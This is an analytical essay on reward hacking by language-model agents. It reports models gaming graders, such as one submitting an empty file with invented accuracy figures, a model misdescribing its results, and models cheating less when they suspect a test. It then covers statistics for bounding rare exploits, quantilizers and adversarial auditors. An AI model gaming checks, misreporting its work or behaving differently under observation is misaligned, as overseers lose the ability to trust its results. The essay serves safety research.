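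Ability isn't a good explanation either. V3 succeeded at 78 per cent of the tasks and R1-Zero at 81 per cent, and the exploits were often very easy. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with three invented numbers as results. V3 was surely capable of writing such a submission too.

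V3 seems to have rarely tried to exploit the grader. Thaman's monitor records an exploit whenever an agent reads anything in the grader's folder, even if the agent doesn't use it. V3's low rate therefore means it hardly ever opened that folder, which takes a single command. This fits the Rarity premise, with the reinforcement-trained model about 20 times more likely to sample the exploit.

But the two models differ in everything that followed their initial training, and Thaman is careful not to attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. Even if reinforcement learning is the cause, it could have produced the gap in at least two ways. It may have made R1-Zero more likely to explore its surroundings. Or some of R1-Zero's training tasks may have had faulty scoring, in which case the exploits were common for R1-Zero because it had already learned similar ones during training.

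The same pattern appears at other companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9 per cent of runs, while its reasoning models ranged from 6.8 per cent for o1 to 11.8 per cent for o3. Overall ability doesn't predict these rates well. The two models that completed the most tasks in the study were Claude Opus 4.5, with 88.5 per cent and no exploits, and o3, with 87.9 per cent and the second-highest exploit rate.

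### Exploits on harder versions of the same tasks

Thaman also made a harder version of each task, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks but the same shortcuts. A successful honest run typically took 23 steps instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
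| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are each too small to be convincing alone, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be luck. A developer who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on the standard tasks would have recorded a rate of zero.

Thaman attributes the increase to shortcuts becoming more attractive when honest work gets harder, even for models whose training normally suppresses cheating. Another possible explanation is that an agent that works longer has more chances to find a shortcut. If every step carried the same small chance of finding one, going from 12 steps to 23 would nearly double the exploit rate. The rates for o3 and R1-Zero rose by a factor of only about 1.7, so extra steps alone could account for their increase. The rates for four models that seldom cheated on the standard tasks rose by factors of 4.5 to 6.5,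 which is harder to explain this way, although these models started from only a few exploits.

Models seem to cheat even on tasks they can do honestly. When Thaman restricted access to the grader's files and made the checks stricter, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, but the success rate fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Most of the exploits must therefore have occurred in runs where the model could have succeeded honestly, or in runs that failed anyway.

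### When stronger models have less reason to cheat

Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that stronger models exploit less. They found that models with higher exam scores had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests.

We should expect this if the weak models gained more from a bad solution, because a model that can write a working database doesn't need one that only passes the tests.

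But because the visible scores were so similar, differences in the gap come almost entirely from differences in the hidden scores. If two models both pass 98 per cent of the visible tests, and one passes 80 per cent of the hidden tests and the other 50, their gaps are 18 and 48 points. The trend is therefore weak evidence of how often the models try to cheat.

A typical failure was a database program that handled each kind of query separately. It passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its parts didn't share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate reward hacking, but the program earned a high score while failing the task, so it is an exploit in the broad sense. It was not a rare exploit, and the learner reached it by making one visible test after another pass.

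Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs whose features worked separately but not together. The clearest narrow exploit, a compiler that looked up stored answers, came from OpenAI's Codex, one of the strongest agents tested. One case can't establish a trend, but as models improve, the gap between features working separately and working together could shrink while narrow exploits become more common.

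Task difficulty also complicates the comparison. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so the relationship is loose. Still, developers usually give stronger agents bigger jobs, and an agent that behaves well on a small program may take a shortcut or fail on a large one.

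### Current models and training against cheating

Impossible tasks remove this difficulty, because no model can do them honestly, however able it is. Anthropic uses such tasks to test its models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety), gives these rates for that model and the weaker Claude Opus 4.6:

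| Impossible task | Instructions | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Nothing about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | Told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The stronger model, Mythos Preview, cheated less in every comparison. It must have been less inclined to cheat, since there was no honest solution for it to find instead and it was presumably at least as able to cheat as Opus 4.6. This is evidence against any general rule that stronger models exploit more, and better evidence than the gap in the programming study.

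A lower rate of cheating in a stronger model doesn't refute the argument about rare exploits, because a developer who changes a model's ability usually changes its training too, including any training against reward hacking. Such training can make an exploit rare for a strong model that would otherwise use it often. An increase in cheating from one model to the next may likewise come from reinforcement learning on badly scored tasks and have little to do with ability. To separate these effects, a developer would need models of different sizes that had been through the same training.

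Instructions can change how often models cheat a good deal without changing what the models are able to do. Roth and colleagues found that all five of their models cheated less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less again when it explicitly forbade exploits, though cheating never stopped completely. Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated somewhat less under that kind of pressure.

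*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside test of Anthropic's models over a couple of days in November. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on average, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Fable 5.2's rate was close to zero on almost every task, and two tasks accounted for most of its cheating.

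The results initially looked so good that peralice suspected the graders were wrongly flagging honest runs. A closer reading showed that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed significantly from those in its code. It also exploited weaknesses in a separate programming task that wasn't designed to test for cheating. peralice tentatively thinks Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

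Fable 5.2's low rate of cheating may be partly due to its recognising the test. On one task with a planted exploit, adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence cut the earlier Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. If Fable 5.2 sometimes suspects a test without being told, then even 34 per cent underestimates how often it cheats when it doesn't suspect one. Suppose it suspected a test in half of the runs without the extra sentence, and cheated in 7 per cent of those. It would then have to cheat in 61 per cent of the other runs to reach 34 per cent overall.

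Anthropic's own tests suggest that this kind of suspicion is becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These audits cover many kinds of behaviour besides reward hacking, and cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how the awareness changed what the model did. If awareness makes newer models more careful during tests, comparisons between generations will understate how often the newer ones cheat elsewhere.

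## What a search that finds no exploit shows

A clean record in weak learners rules out some possibilities. How much it rules out depends on how many attempts the learners made and whether the next learner will make the same kind of attempts. The argument's conclusion that good behaviour in weak learners does not predict good behaviour in strong ones is therefore too sweeping as stated.

### The rule of three

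By the discovery formula, n independent attempts are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n.

After 1,000 clean attempts, p could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean about 30 exploits in the next 10,000 attempts. These figures are upper limits, and p may be much lower. If p were 1 in 10,000, the test would come out clean 90 per cent of the time, and the next 10,000 attempts would contain one exploit on average. A clean result doesn't distinguish either case from a p of zero.

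Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. Similarly, if a monitor detects only half of the exploits, the limit doubles to 6/n, so 1,000 attempts with no detected exploits are compatible with 60 exploits in the next 10,000 attempts.

Published results often leave out the information needed to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0 per cent doesn't establish a count of zero unless the developer also gives the number of attempts or explains the rounding. Four exploits in 10,000 attempts would round to 0.0 per cent. Some developers give a model up to 30 attempts at each task but count only the tasks, not the attempts. Attempts at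 the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so ten tasks with 30 attempts each can't be treated as 300 independent attempts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a 520-prompt test that finds no instance of a harmful behaviour should shift someone's confidence between two possible rates of that behaviour, one twice the other. If the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, and someone who started out undecided would become 93 per cent confident of that rate. If the rates are 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, and the same person would become 56 per cent confident of it. A clean test of this size is therefore good evidence against a common exploit but very little evidence against a rare one.

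### Measuring rates too low to sample

A small test can miss rare failures. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write code that always takes the same time to compare secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 attempts each, the original and fine-tuned models typically produced no failures. Either could still have been failing 0.15 per cent of the time, so the test couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had. The same arithmetic applies to reward exploits, though this failure isn't one.

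Their cheaper method makes the failure common, measures it there and works back. For each possible next token u (a word or part of a word), they compare its probability under the original model, p_M, with its probability under the fine-tuned one, p_N. They then sample from an exaggerated model:

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α[log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 the original, while positive values go further in the direction that fine-tuning moved away from. If fine-tuning halved the probability of an insecure token from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, for example, setting α to 4 raises it to about 14 per cent.

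At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. The researchers used the token probabilities in those failures to work out how quickly the failure rate changes with α, then extended a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to the two real models. Of the 41 estimates they made in this and similar tests, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting.

Other methods don't need a second model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model but keep shifting their sampling towards partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities as low as one in a billion, describes breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might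 consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. This works best when something measurable changes on the way to the event, just as a search finds an exploit sooner when the reward rises gradually on the way to it.

All these methods estimate the rate of a failure that someone has already described. A developer could use them to estimate how often a model edits the test script, but not to put an upper limit on how often it uses exploits that nobody has thought of.

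### Forecasting from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what a model would do over many more prompts than they had tested. A few prompts usually account for much of the risk, and the worst prompt in 100,000 is likely to be worse than any in a test of 1,000.

1. For each of m test prompts, measure the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question. For a specific response, the model's own token probabilities give this directly, even if p is far too small for the response to turn up in sampling.
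2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods. For many distributions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern but don't prove that it holds for language models.

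On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the worst prompt's −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast p is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2 per cent, for the worst prompt in 10,000, and 1.7 per cent for the worst in 100,000. A developer who sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no exploit.

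Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The other 28 per cent must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

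They also used the forecasting method on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, varying the instructions to the model instead of the prompts. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

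These forecasts are useful, though the models are now old and the largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold. They depend on ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can change the slope of the line. They also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the model stays the same. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model, which breaks the first assumption. The second assumption also fails in reinforcement learning, because each update changes every elicitation probability.

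### When the next learner is different

The rule of three bounds the exploit rate of the tested learner. If the next learner is up to K times as likely to produce some behaviour, the bound for that behaviour becomes K × 3/n, and the test does not bound K.

In the mathematics experiments of Lyu and colleagues, a test of 1,000 answers from the original model would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding no empty answers. That result would have suggested that the model gave empty answers at most 0.3 per cent of the time. After brief fine-tuning, the model gave one type of empty answer about 4 per cent of the time.

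A test can also find no exploit because the learner does very little. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. Removing the agents' screenshots in a set of 200 cases reduced unsafe actions from 13.0 to 4.1 per cent, but raised the share of cases in which the agents did nothing useful from 35.3 to 77.0 per cent. Among the remaining cases, about a fifth were unsafe with screenshots, and a slightly smaller share were unsafe without them. The agents without screenshots looked much safer mainly because they acted less often, so their results would be a poor guide to the safety of an agent that could see the screen.

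### Limiting how far a learner can move

One way to limit K is to build a learner that can't make any behaviour more than K times as likely as it was in a trusted source. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a design, called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by proxy reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q, where the actions keep their original relative probabilities.

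A quantilizer samples from the top-scoring fraction q of its base distribution. An exploit with probability p in the base distribution can account for at most p of that q, so the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most p/q. If p is one in a million and q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer chooses the exploit at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. A maximiser would choose it every time if it had the highest score.

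Best-of-n is a rough way to build a quantilizer, since the best of 100 attempts usually comes from about the top 1 per cent. It makes a behaviour at most n times as likely as in a single attempt, so 100 attempts give the same limit of one in 10,000. Whether the search is safe then depends only on how large n is. With a million attempts, best-of-n would return the exploit 63 per cent of the time.

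The protection disappears when the exploit is common. The date table had a p of 1 in 1,000, so a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent could submit it at most 10 per cent of the time, and it would reach that limit because the table has the top score. If p is 1 per cent or more, the limit is 100 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a similar result for an agent choosing among places that appear to give a high reward. If 1,000 places appear to give at least 0.9 and ten of them are actually worth nothing, a random choice is worth at least 0.89 on average, ignoring travel time. If 900 are worth nothing, the guaranteed average falls to 0.09.

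A developer also needs evidence that the base distribution rarely produces exploits, and the rule of three determines how much. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million clean attempts. After only 1,000, p could be 0.3 per cent, and the upper limit on the quantilizer's chance of choosing an exploit is 30 per cent. Human behaviour may be a better base than a model's for some exploits. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, as the policies in the traffic simulation did to raise the average speed. But if a base model has learned from another model's cheating, a developer can't assume that it rarely produces exploits.

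Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. Suppose an exploit takes two particular actions in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Quantilizing over pairs of actions at 1 per cent limits the exploit's probability to 1 in 10,000, but quantilizing each action separately allows each a probability of up to 1 in 10, and so the pair up to 1 in 100.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee on average performance also requires the proxy to err in only one direction. If the proxy leaves out only harms, and these average k in the base distribution, they average at most k/q for the quantilizer. This bound can fail if the proxy also leaves out benefits. For example, if 1 per cent of actions in the base distribution do 100 points of unmeasured harm and another 1 per cent do 100 points of unmeasured good, the average unmeasured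 effect is zero. But if the harmful actions score highest on the proxy, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent picks only harmful actions.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with faulty rewards. In the pinball game, a learner could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers trained on human play did better on the true reward than reinforcement learning in all three games. A quantilizer with q at 1 per cent clearly beat plain imitation in one game, but in the other two, including pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. There were only 380 recorded pinball games, so a quantilizer using the top 1 per cent had about four to learn from. Quantilizers are safest when the trusted data already contain enough good solutions, which limits their use for tasks that people can't do well.

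### Training a searcher to find the flaws first

A developer can search for exploits before training the learner, instead of restraining it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* with two networks and a fixed reward model. One network, the Hacker, is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to get high scores without being caught. The other, the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability, A, that an answer is genuine.

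Beigi and colleagues train the Auditor on answers that people preferred and on suspicious answers by the Hacker. An answer counts as suspicious if it scores higher than the preferred one, but the accompanying change in the reward model's internal activity differs from the usual change between bad and good answers. They then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy, multiplying its reward by Aᵞ, where A is the Auditor's score and γ sets how strongly a low score reduces the reward.

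On programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cheated 3.8 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning and 56.9 per cent after ordinary training. The rate was 43.7 per cent with a KL penalty, 32.3 per cent when the reward model was retrained on the Hacker's answers, and 18.4 per cent with the Auditor. The model trained with the Auditor also solved slightly more problems than the one with ordinary training (38.4 against 37.1 per cent), but it still cheated almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

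Beigi and colleagues keep the Auditor frozen because they expect later training to put milder pressure on the reward model than the Hacker did. That is plausible in their experiments, where the Hacker and the new policy start from the same model. But the new policy also earns more when the Auditor judges its answers genuine, so training can favour exploits that the Auditor misses. The argument about rare exploits concerns a harder case, in which the later learner is a stronger searcher than the earlier one.

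If the later learner only makes more attempts of the same kind, the rule of three still applies. An audit that finds no exploit in 100,000 attempts limits p to 3 in 100,000, so 10 million attempts in training could contain up to 300 exploits. If p were one in a million, the audit would miss the exploit 90 per cent of the time, but training would almost certainly find it, with about ten exploits expected in 10 million attempts. Ten rewarded exploits might not be enough for the exploit to spread, since it took hundreds in the mathematics experiments.

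A learner that searches differently is harder to allow for. The Auditor's results on unfamiliar exploits illustrate the difficulty. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on programming exploits, it ranked a genuine program above an exploit 84 per cent of the time. This fell to 58 per cent when they trained it on flattery and 55 per cent when they trained it on padding answers to make them longer, where guessing would give 50. The Auditor trained on flattery still reduced cheating on programming from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent, but it would be unwise to treat its failure to flag a program as evidence that the program is genuine.

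Kaur's analysis can be used to quantify how strongly a clean audit suggests that a scorer is sound. Suppose an auditor reports a flaw in 90 per cent of flawed scorers and 10 per cent of sound ones. A clean audit is then nine times as likely if the scorer is sound as if it is flawed. If the auditor instead reports flaws in 85 per cent of sound scorers, a clean audit is only 1.5 times as likely. A developer can estimate these rates by planting known exploits, but the estimates only apply to exploits like the planted ones. Similarly, a clean audit based on a fixed list of tricks, like Ray's, is only evidence about exploits like those on the list.

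Jones and colleagues warn that optimising for a bad behaviour can turn up examples too rare to matter in practice, while still missing common ones if the optimiser searches in the wrong place. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that the forecast reflects the prompts the model actually receives.

Repeated checks make even more sense during reinforcement learning, because each one tests the current policy. Once an exploit appears in 1 per cent of attempts, about 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The checks need to be frequent, though, because under plain policy gradient a very rare exploit stays below 1 per cent for nearly all the time before it takes over, leaving little time to catch it.
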